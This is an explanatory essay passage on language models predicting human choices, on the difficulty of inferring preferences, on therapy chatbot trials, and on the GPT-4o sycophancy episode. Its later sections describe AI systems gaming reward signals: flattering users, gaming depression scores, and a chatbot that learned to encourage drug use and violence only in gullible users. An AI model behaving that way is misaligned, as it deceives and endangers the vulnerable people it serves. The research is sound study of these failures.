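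Newer base models in the Qwen family predicted people better than older ones. Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison, whether it trained the model to follow instructions (an average d of 0.11), reason step by step (0.14) or handle images (0.07). These effects are small, but the one from instruction training has grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-trained models' single best guesses were also right less often. Overconfidence alone does not explain this, because a model that only underestimated the randomness in human choices should still have best guesses that are right as often as before.

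The loss was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models absorb people's mental shortcuts and biases from text, and that developers then train them to give the correct answer instead. This could be a problem for a tutoring program, which needs to predict which wrong answer a pupil is likely to give. Training that makes a model better at fractions could make it worse at predicting the mistakes of pupils who struggle with them.

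The base model can make the prediction better than the assistant built from it, so the problem is not missing knowledge, and a designer could keep the base model as a separate predictor. Further training does not always make predictions worse. On Psych-201 tasks it was not trained on, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. This result is also more favorable to small amounts of specific training than the results for the smaller models, perhaps because Centaur started from a much larger one.

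Binz and colleagues put each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available, before the transcript. This barely improved predictions, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 to 0.02. The effect was negligible even in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behaviour, so at least part of the failure is due to the models. The details may also add little because the transcript already contains the person's earlier choices. After fifty trials at a slot machine, those choices may predict the next one better than nationality does. Profiles did help models predict life satisfaction in the World Values Survey, but those models had no earlier answers to the same question.

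### Shortcuts in the choice record

If a person repeats their previous choice on 90% of trials, a model that always gives a repeat a 90% probability will score 0.33 without any information about the task. That score is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 72%. Several critics suspect that Centaur does something similar. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur still beat specialised models when given only the record of choices, but did worse than them on some tasks when given the task without the choices.

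Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the sequence of keys, it beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with one to press J every time, whatever else the text contained. Centaur did not follow this instruction and still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did.

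Liu and Ding infer that Centaur does not understand instructions. The order to press J is weak evidence for this, because the rest of the transcript showed a person who often pressed other keys, and a good predictor would conclude that this person was not following the order. Deleting the instructions also leaves a lot of information, because the transcript still describes each tree and the points it earned. The results from transcripts that kept only the keys pressed are more troubling, though on every task Centaur did significantly better with the full text than with any altered version.

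Oh and Gobet repeated this kind of test on 27 experiments, removing information in stages and measuring how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. For example, if guessing between two options scores 0.69 (lower is better), and a model scores 0.49 with the full text and 0.59 with the reduced text, it has kept half its advantage. Without instructions, their models kept 84% on average. Oh and Gobet then also replaced the details of what people saw and what happened, so that "50 points" became "some points", and the average fell to −12%, slightly worse than guessing. With only the choices and a minimal statement of the options, it fell to −26%.

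On most tasks, then, the models depend on what the participants saw and were told. The negative figures probably exaggerate this dependence, because a model that lacked information could guess and score zero. Scores below zero suggest that the altered text disrupted the models' predictions because it was unlike anything in their training data. Oh and Gobet also tested their own models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, rather than Centaur. But they found that the choice record was enough on the two sequential tasks their set shared with Xie and Zhu's study, so the disagreement seems to be largely about which tasks to look at.

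In a second test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people saw unrelated sets of three objects and picked the odd one out, so the order of the earlier sets should make no difference. In the other, each offer of money now or later depended on the person's previous answer. Shuffling hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in the first experiment but did change them in the second, as it should.

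Predicting the next choice is also easier than predicting a whole session. Given a real person's choices so far, the habit-based model from the start of this discussion is usually right about the next one. But if it had to generate every choice itself, it would keep pulling the same lever long after the machine had stopped paying. Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur this way, feeding its own choices back to it. In a task where the better of two machines becomes the worse one halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without fine-tuning predicted single choices less well but adapted better. On a card-sorting test new to it, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

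The evidence conflicts on whether Centaur behaves like people when it runs on its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues had tested this in a different slot-machine task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people did, 54.1 points against 52.8, and explored in a similar way. People explore more when they have more turns left, but Namazova and colleagues tried the same task and did not find this pattern in Centaur. An agent planning months of conversations with someone would also have to base each prediction on its earlier predictions and not on what the person had done.

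### Prediction and explanation

Many cognitive scientists also object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. Bowers and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, and add that Centaur behaves wildly implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol, their tests found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that the same method could fit data that no human would produce. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a network trained on data with that pattern would learn to predict it. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), Orr and colleagues compare Centaur to someone who reads the start of a story about a person in an experiment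 and guesses how it continues.

An agent with a goal about minds could accept most of this, because it needs forecasts and can use a good one without a theory of memory. Lacking a theory becomes a problem when the agent moves people into circumstances unlike those in the data. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) warn in *Snake Oil or Panacea?* that predictions of behaviour based on language models can fail outside the range of their training data, and that the standard checks do not reveal these failures.

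A model that predicts people's choices well can also help explain them. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one well. Binz and colleagues asked another language model to explain the choices, and it proposed that people counted the good ratings and used the most reliable expert only to break ties. The team then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. An easily understood model, a weighted mixture of counting good ratings and following the more reliable expert, fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

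### One slice of cake, three explanations

That rule describes how people choose a product, but not whether they are glad to have it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a gap of this kind remains however well a system predicts behaviour. The paper describes a person using a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer who learns π completely still has one equation with two unknowns, p and R.

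Suppose Ana chooses cake over an apple whenever a waiter offers her both. Three explanations fit her behavior. In the first, she likes cake, so her reward is 1 for cake and 0 for the apple, and her rational planner picks the option with the higher reward. In the second, she hates cake, so her reward is −1 for cake and 0 for the apple, and her perverse planner picks the option with the lower reward. In the third, she doesn't care, so her reward is 0 for both, and her planner picks cake out of habit, whatever the rewards are.

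All three explanations predict that Ana takes the cake. Observing more of her lunches, even at new restaurants, would not show which explanation is true, because Armstrong and Mindermann's construction works for a policy that covers every situation. A cake shop doesn't need to know which is true, since she will buy the cake anyway. But an agent whose goal is to give Ana what she wants should offer her cake under the first explanation and keep it away from her under the second, and it doesn't need to do either under the third.

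Hedging does not protect the agent from a large loss either. Suppose Ana's reward is either 1 for cake and −1 for the apple, or the reverse, and the agent serves her cake with probability q. If she likes cake, the agent falls short of the best possible result by 2(1 − q) on average, and if she hates it, by 2q. Whatever q is, at least one of these losses is 1 or more, and the worst possible loss is 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, for any policy the agent follows, some reward function consistent with Ana's behaviour makes the loss at least half of the maximum.

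Asking Ana is sensible, but the proof still applies because what she says is also behaviour. If she hated cake but always acted against her preferences, she would say that she loves it. To believe her, the agent must already assume that people's statements about their tastes are mostly true.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

The perverse explanation seems absurd, and the obvious reason to reject it is that it is needlessly complicated. Scientists reject countless odd theories for this reason. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

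Any explanation of Ana's behaviour can generate that behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three explanations can be built by adding a line or two of code to that program, so all three are close to the minimum length. The habit explanation, for instance, runs the program and adds a reward of zero. All three explanations are crude because they attribute everything Ana does either to what she wants or to habit, and don't allow for ordinary mistakes.

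A realistic explanation is that Ana likes cake, also wants to lose weight, and gives in too easily when the trolley arrives. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that explanations like this are much longer than the crude ones because they must specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, more for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of people's wants would have to separate that effect from how much they like chocolate.

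They offer this part as a conjecture, without proof. One objection is that the realistic explanation might also be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if people do work that way. The true laws of physics are complicated too, and someone could always replace them with a bare list of everything that happens, yet few physicists think this makes simplicity useless to them. The conjecture therefore depends on whether something shorter produces the same behaviour, which the size of the realistic explanation alone can't settle.

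Even if that objection succeeds, another explanation fits Ana's behaviour equally well. It reverses both parts of the true explanation, so that Ana wants the opposite of what she really wants and her planner aims for the opposite of what it really aims for. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is identical, and the program is only a few symbols longer. If those symbols add three bits, the usual way of turning length into probability makes the reversed explanation one-eighth as likely as the true one. An agent with power over someone's life should want better odds than that, and in a different programming language the reversed explanation might be shorter.

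### Modest assumptions about rationality

People do not have this trouble with one another. Most people who watch Ana eat will agree that she likes cake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that these "normative assumptions" do not come from observation alone. They hope that a minimal set will be enough for a system to infer the rest from data.

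Researchers often assume that people are rational apart from random noise, so that the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. If Ana takes the cake 80% of the time and the apple otherwise, she picks the cake four times as often, so its value to her is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4 units. This assumption rules out the perverse Ana, but it also treats every regular mistake as a preference. Suppose Ana orders fruit whenever she chooses a day ahead, and takes the cake only when it is in front of her. A model that allows only for noise will assign her two conflicting tastes, while one that allows for temptation can explain both choices. Owain Evans and colleagues have built systems that infer a person's preferences along with a few specific biases like this one.

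Such assumptions require little information. A sentence or two is enough to exclude the three crude explanations, though not less crude ones, such as a person who is rational about everything except cake. Language models may already have learned most of what is needed to exclude those too. Their training text is full of people describing one another as tempted, regretful, stubborn or in denial, so a model can predict how most observers would interpret Ana's lunch. Somebody still has to decide that the agent should rely on those interpretations, and further pretraining cannot replace that decision. The decision resembles the short specification in the debate over GPT-4, where the designers would tell a system to ask a language model what is good.

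Observers do not always agree, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The brain may also contain nothing that corresponds to a reward function and a separate planner. In that case, whether Ana's weakness for the trolley is part of what she wants or an obstacle to it would depend partly on how people choose to describe her, and a better brain scan would not settle the question.

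## Chatbots built to relieve depression

People who seek treatment for depression have already said what they want, so a chatbot built to help them has a clearer goal than the observer in the example of Ana's cake, but it still needs to know what to say to them. Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire began building such a chatbot, Therabot, in 2019, and the hours they spent on it give a rough estimate of the work needed to acquire that knowledge. General chatbots have improved greatly since then, and a few trials have tested whether specialised ones still do better.

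### Forums, transcripts and expert dialogues

The clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz first trained their chatbot on posts from online forums where people discuss their mental health. In the podcast *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*, Jacobson says this was a sensible place to start, because research had found that peer networks, such as those for cancer survivors, improve mental health. But the model learned to talk like the people it was supposed to help. The Daily Beast's *The strange nervous rise of the therapist chatbot* quotes one of its replies: "I want my life to be over."

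The team then trained a model on psychotherapy transcripts. It reproduced therapists' bad habits, such as quickly tracing a user's problems to a parent. Clinical experts rated fewer than 15% of its replies in simulated conversations as appropriate, according to Jacobson's slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*.

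Finally, psychiatrists and psychologists on the team wrote their own dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Colleagues reviewed every dialogue. After training on these dialogues, the model gave appropriate replies more than 85% of the time. The team reached that figure some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

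The model may have learned a good deal from the forums and transcripts about what helps depressed people, and failed because it didn't use that knowledge. A network trained to predict text produces a likely next message, and on a support forum the likely reply to a despairing post may be another despairing post. The experts' dialogues taught the model about treatment and also showed it how to behave. Developers now teach assistants much of that behaviour in post-training, so the same dialogues would probably improve a current model by less than the jump from 15% to 85%.

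Two later projects support this reading. In *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2024), researchers had a large general model write therapy transcripts, then fine-tuned three much smaller models on them. If such transcripts are good enough, the large model already had the knowledge and no expert had to write it down again. However, the patient in their tests was another language model, so the tests couldn't show whether the therapy relieves depression.

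The other project is Ash, a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, describe training a general model on more than 900,000 hours of mental health transcripts, the kind of material that had failed at Dartmouth. They then fine-tuned it on therapy conversations and corrections from clinicians. It passed about 88% of its clinical test prompts. Ash may have avoided the clichés because of the later training, because it started from a stronger model, or because it had far more data. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

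### One hundred thousand hours

Jacobson estimates that a team of over 100 people spent more than 100,000 hours on Therabot, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. This includes engineering and testing, so the clinical knowledge accounts for only part of it.

Much of the time went on covering a wide range of conditions, because a therapist has to be ready for all the common mental health problems, as Jacobson explained in Geisel School of Medicine's *Dartmouth researchers look to meld therapy apps with modern AI*, and people often have several at once. The right response can also be the opposite of the obvious one. Someone with social anxiety needs to face feared situations in gradually harder steps, even though this is unpleasant. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may keep asking for reassurance, and a chatbot that gives it can make the disorder worse.

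If a million people used Therabot, the 100,000 hours would come to six minutes per person, whereas a human therapist would have to spend several hours on each. The team can also keep the expert dialogues when it changes the underlying model, Jacobson told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*. He said the trial versions used Falcon and Llama 2, two open language models that others have since surpassed. (Valley News (2026) reports that the team trained its own model from scratch, but by Jacobson's account only the training data was new.) Gathering therapeutic knowledge this way therefore takes much less work per person than the electrode recordings used in brain stimulation, which surgeons have to repeat for each patient.

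### The 2025 trial

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to have access to the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted the Therabot group to talk, and for another four they could use it as they wished. On average, they used it for about six hours over 24 separate days, though most people abandon mental health apps within days.

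Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating-disorder group. Jacobson gives effect sizes (d) of 0.90 for depression, 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for eating disorders. If improvements follow a bell curve, a d of 0.90 means the average Therabot user with depression improved more than about 82% of the people on the waiting list.

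A waiting list controls for natural recovery, since both groups have the same chance of getting better by themselves, but it doesn't control for hope, attention or the novelty of a new app. Hull and colleagues cite an estimate that placebo effects in digital treatments come to about 0.28, which would explain some of Therabot's advantage but not most of it. Staff also read every message in near real time, ready to step in, although Heinz says unsafe or inappropriate replies were infrequent.

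Comparing Therabot with a waiting list also cannot show which of its features caused the improvement. The Mental Elf, a research blog, lists three possible explanations from the trial's paper: the grounding in established therapies, the unrestricted access, and the natural, open-ended conversation. ChatGPT also offers the last two, so if they account for most of the benefit, the expert dialogues added little.

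Other trials have found smaller effects. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines ten studies of CBT chatbots, with 1,301 participants, and estimates a benefit of 0.40 for depression and almost none for anxiety. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative chatbots that puts the benefit for depression at 0.21. A more cautious calculation in the same meta-analysis could not rule out zero, and only two of the 20 trials were rated as having a low risk of bias. Therabot's better result might reflect better training. But its participants also had diagnosed or high-risk conditions, which left more room for improvement, and they were compared with people on a waiting list, which makes a benefit easier to show.

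### Specialised chatbots against ChatGPT

Kuta, Novak and colleagues compared a specialised chatbot with a general one in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026). They randomly divided 147 English-speaking adults, none in psychiatric treatment, into three groups. One used ChatMind, an app that leads people through solution-focused therapy, in which they work out a small step that would improve their situation. Another talked to ChatGPT, mostly the GPT-4o model, as if it were a therapy chatbot. The third received no intervention. The researchers measured depression with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), which is scored from 0 to 27, with higher scores for worse symptoms.

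After three weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment, and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. The estimated difference between the two chatbots was 0.19 points in ChatMind's favour, with a 95% interval from 2.59 in its favour to 2.20 against it, so either could be modestly better. A trial needs about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a d of 0.44. This one had 44 and 60, and more than a third of them never completed the final survey. Only 39% of people finished all nine sessions with ChatMind, compared with 62% with ChatGPT, perhaps because ChatMind users had to obtain a promotional code first.

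The ChatMind company had adapted an existing model with prompts and added structure instead of training a new one. Adapting a model this way costs far less than writing a library of expert dialogues. The psychologist Shannon Wiltsey Stirman likewise told Spichak, in *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* (2026), that the trial had not used a specially designed foundation model. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether Therabot's kind of training is worthwhile. Public research funds paid for the study, but its lead author worked for the company that owns ChatMind, so the lack of a clear win for the app is more believable.

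A larger trial had a different result. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild depression or anxiety to one of four groups for 28 days: Nancy, a chatbot based on a language model specialised for counselling; ChatGPT; an e-book about mental health; or a waiting list. Nancy users' PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.13 points more than those of ChatGPT users (interval 0.59 to 3.66). The effect size (d) was 0.44, which means a randomly chosen Nancy user would do better than a randomly chosen ChatGPT user about 62% of the time. Nancy users also did better on anxiety, by 1.58 points on a 21-point scale.

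These two trials are consistent, since Zhu and colleagues' 2.13 points falls inside the earlier interval. Weighting each result by its precision gives an average advantage of about 1.6 points for the specialised chatbot, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 2.9. This average is a fair guess if ChatMind and Nancy are similar enough to combine, which is doubtful.

The trials differ in how much ChatGPT helped compared with no treatment. In the Chinese trial, Nancy beat the waiting list by 2.95 points, not much more than either chatbot did in Kuta and colleagues' trial. But ChatGPT must have beaten it by only about 0.8 points, a third of its benefit in the earlier trial. Nancy's advantage therefore comes as much from ChatGPT doing poorly as from Nancy doing well. The language, the version of ChatGPT or the instructions could explain ChatGPT's weaker result. Kuta and colleagues had told people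 to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, which may be most of what a specialised app gets people to do.

People given the e-book ended up 5.81 points worse than people given Nancy, and nearly three points worse than people given nothing. A self-help book is unlikely to do that much harm. Some participants may have hoped for a chatbot and answered the final questionnaire more gloomily because they were disappointed to get a book. If so, disappointment could also explain some of the gap between Nancy and ChatGPT, since many participants may have already known ChatGPT and been disappointed to get it.

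### Better sessions and better patients

Comparing the same general model with and without a specialised addition is a cleaner way to measure what specialisation adds. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine, reports a trial of this kind. The researchers' company, Limbic, makes a layer of clinical reasoning software that sits on top of a general language model. In the trial, 227 people had a live session with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3 alone, with one of these models plus the layer, or with a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts for skill in CBT without knowing who or what had conducted the session.

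Sessions with the layer scored 43% higher on average than those with the general model alone, and also scored higher than the human therapists' sessions. The layer helped all four models about equally. If general ability could replace clinical structure, the best model should have gained least, but the four were probably too close in ability for this to be a strong test.

Clinicians in the trial rated the quality of sessions, but the trial did not measure the health of the people in them. Such ratings are a proxy for benefit, and Limbic's own earlier research gives a reason not to rely on such proxies. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) compared the company's app with digital CBT workbooks. People engaged with the app 2.4 times as much, but over six weeks it was only as effective as the workbooks.

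Rollwage and colleagues also analysed records from 8,920 people who used the app in ordinary life. Among those with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But the layer switches on mainly during structured therapeutic sessions, and people who take part in many of those are likely to be more motivated. Some users were also seeing a human therapist.

None of these trials shows what Therabot's expert dialogues add to a good general model. To find out, researchers would have to compare one model with and without the dialogues, in the same app, and measure patients' health. Jacobson told Spichak that his team has internal data showing that Therabot is superior, but that they will not run a trial against general models because those models "can be profoundly unsafe". The worry is reasonable, but many people already talk to general models about their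 mental health with nobody monitoring the conversations. A trial in which staff read every message, as they did in Therabot's, would be safer than this unmonitored use.

The psychiatrist John Torous thinks the makers of specialised chatbots will have to run such comparisons, since general models are quickly becoming larger and safer. GPT-4o, the model in Kuta and colleagues' trial, is already far behind OpenAI's current models. But specialised chatbots can improve too, because they can be rebuilt on each new general model.

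The case for specialised training may be stronger for preventing rare harmful replies than for reducing average symptoms. Hull and colleagues report that Ash scored 1.39 on a set of simulated conversations designed to expose harmful replies, while the median of nine leading general models was 4.48 (lower is safer). A trial of a few hundred people would probably miss such a difference, because seriously harmful replies are uncommon. However, Ash's own developer ran these tests, and a general model with a careful prompt and a filter for crisis messages might close much of the gap.

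### What the PHQ-9 counts

In most of these trials, "relieving depression" means lowering a person's score on the PHQ-9 questionnaire. People rate how often they have had each of nine problems in the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The problems are little interest or pleasure, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, being slowed down or restless, and thoughts of death or self-harm.

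The score is the plain sum, so people with different symptoms can have the same one. Someone who sleeps badly, feels exhausted, eats too little and can't concentrate nearly every day scores 12, as does someone who feels no pleasure, is miserable, thinks of himself as a failure and thinks about death nearly every day. Nancy's advantage of 2.13 points is about the same as the difference between sleeping badly nearly every day and sleeping badly on several days.

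Kuta and colleagues cite 3.3 points as the smallest change on the PHQ-9 that usually matters to a patient. The average improvement with each chatbot in their trial was smaller than this, and so was Nancy's lead over ChatGPT. But a small average can include large benefits for a minority. Hull and colleagues classed 57% of Ash's users as non-responding, yet the group as a whole improved by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks.

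The PHQ-9 also gives everyone without symptoms the same score, zero. They may be cheerful, bored or merely all right, but an agent rewarded for low scores would have no reason to help them further. The trials suggest that this limitation matters in practice. In the trial of Nancy, positive and negative affect did not differ significantly between the groups, although symptom scores did. Kuta and colleagues found that neither chatbot significantly changed well-being or how far depression interfered with people's lives. In the meta-analysis that Yesil summarises, chatbots reduced negative affect moderately but did not significantly raise positive affect.

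One explanation is that chatbots help people sleep, concentrate and get things done before they help them feel good. Kuta and colleagues point out that CBT in particular seems to be better at reducing bad feelings than at producing pleasant ones. But this doesn't fit the trial of Nancy very well, because negative affect did not differ between the groups there either. Nancy's users ended up more than a standard deviation less depressed than the e-book readers, so it would be surprising if they felt just as bad. Either the affect questionnaire failed to detect a real change, or the PHQ-9 scores exaggerated one. The scores could have been exaggerated because participants knew which treatment they had received and could fairly easily tell which answers would count as a success.

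The easiest way for an agent to optimise the score would be to change people's answers. It could persuade people that being tired most days is normal, so that they stop reporting it. It could also lose the patients who are not improving, since people who leave don't fill in the last questionnaire. Hull and colleagues included only users who had completed at least one follow-up, which tends to leave out those who found the app useless and deleted it early.

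For therapy, rewarding a chatbot for how people feel during or just after a conversation may be worse than rewarding it for improved PHQ-9 scores. Jacobson says that a good session often leaves people exhausted. A system that maximised immediate relief would steer a socially anxious user away from parties and give more reassurance to someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Training on users' approval has already produced chatbots that agree too readily. The PHQ-9 covers two weeks, which gives an unpleasant exercise some time to help.

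### Beyond two months

Two weeks is still short for an illness that often returns. ChatMind's trial lasted three weeks, Nancy's four and Therabot's eight, and few trials of generative chatbots have followed people for more than three months. A longer trial could show whether people relapse when they stop using the chatbot or have learned something they can use without it.

It could also settle a disagreement about constant availability. Jacobson thinks people benefit from Therabot only if they come to trust and rely on it to some extent. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with no role in the project, told Valley News that access at any hour could make people dependent. He deliberately offers his own patients such access only in emergencies. Heinz acknowledges the risk and says some participants seemed disappointed when the trial ended. PHQ-9 scores at eight weeks don't show whether someone has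 recovered or is fine only while the chatbot is available.

Ash has the longest record so far. After 12 months, its users' depression scores were still about one standard deviation below where they started, and at ten weeks they also reported less loneliness and more social contact. Only 35% of them used the app in the second half of the year, so most of those who stayed well apparently did so without using it. But the study had no comparison group, and many participants would have felt better a year later anyway. People tend to answer an advertisement for a mental health app when they feel especially bad, and participants needed a score of at least 10 for depression or anxiety to enter the study.

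A year-long randomised trial would need to keep some people away from all chatbots, which is hard now that most phones have them. Comparing a specialised chatbot with a general one avoids this problem, but the general one may be obsolete before the results are in. An AI agent that wanted to learn what relieves depression lastingly would also have to wait a year to find out who had stayed well, however quickly it could read everything written about therapy.

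## GPT-4o and training on user approval

Most people who talk to a chatbot never fill in a depression questionnaire, so its developer usually judges how well it serves them by their approval, measured as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply or a preference between two replies. Approval costs almost nothing to collect and arrives within seconds. In April 2025 OpenAI gave it more influence over GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

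### The April 2025 update

OpenAI explained what had happened in a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and then at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company uses several weighted reward signals in reinforcement learning, covering whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it.

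The April update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on its own, including greater use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. With a weight of 1 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, the honest reply totals 0.85 and the flattering one 0.80. If the thumbs weight rises to 0.8, the totals become 1.00 and 1.04. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although neither signal has changed and nobody has decided that flattery is good.

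Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so it had much the same weakness as the new reward signal and was unlikely to reveal that weakness.

Some of the staff who test each model by hand said this one felt slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and none of the release tests measured it. The test results were good, and OpenAI released the model despite the staff's concerns because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

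The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides praising users, the new model endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

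### How much of a high rating is real

Even without flattery, a high rating overstates how good a reply is. Let B be a reply's true benefit to the user, and let the rating be R = B + E, where E is an error. Suppose that B and E are independent and that both are normally distributed around zero, so a positive number means better than average. If V_B and V_E are their variances, then for a reply with rating r:

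expected benefit = r × V_B / (V_B + V_E)

The fraction is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences in benefit. If the benefit variance and the error variance are equal, half of an apparent gain is real. If the error variance is three times as large, a quarter is. In the earlier example of ten policies with identical effects, the fraction was zero, so the winner's lead was all error.

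Suppose both standard deviations are 1, and a developer generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest rating. With ten replies, the chosen reply has an average rating of about 2.2 and an average true benefit of about 1.1. With 100, the averages are about 3.5 and 1.8. The gap between rating and benefit widens with more replies, which is a mild form of Goodhart's law, but the user still benefits more when the developer chooses from 100 replies than from ten.

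That result depends on the bell curve. If a few replies have enormous errors, a wide search will mostly find those replies, and the highest-rated ones may bring hardly any benefit.

### Raising the error directly

The errors so far have been accidental, but a model can also learn to cause them. Suppose that flattery adds 0.6 to the error in a reply's rating and takes 0.2 off the reply's benefit, because it replaces a correction the user needed. The rating rises by 0.4. The one-half rule would imply that the user gained 0.2, when the user actually lost 0.2. The rule assumes that errors don't depend on what the model does. Collecting more ratings would not reveal the mistake, because flattery inflates all of them.

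In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training has this effect. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, here people's comparisons of replies. Sycophancy usually means excessive agreement or flattery, and the paper measures it by how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. The training rewards high-scoring replies but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reward, and β measures how strongly the training favours high-reward replies.

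Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its replies, and agreeing replies always earn one point more than corrections. Training raises that share to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise the share to just under 3%. A model that already assigns high probability to the correct answer is therefore much less likely to become sycophantic.

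More generally, agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(βr) than corrections. Under light training, this happens when agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Under heavy training, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough, even if corrections score better on average. Optimisation only amplifies a bias already in the reward, which Shapira and colleagues trace to the people who compare the replies. In their experiments, such biases were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration tested.

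### Learning which users to flatter

A better understanding of people can make the problem worse. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, and gave it a thumbs-up if it supported them. The chatbot had been through safety training and at first gave sensible advice, but within a few rounds of training on the ratings, it was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

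The team then ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, and those of the 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on it. It learned to encourage these users and give everyone else good advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%, so a model that can tell the two groups apart earns the highest reward. The result did not depend on descriptions of gullibility.

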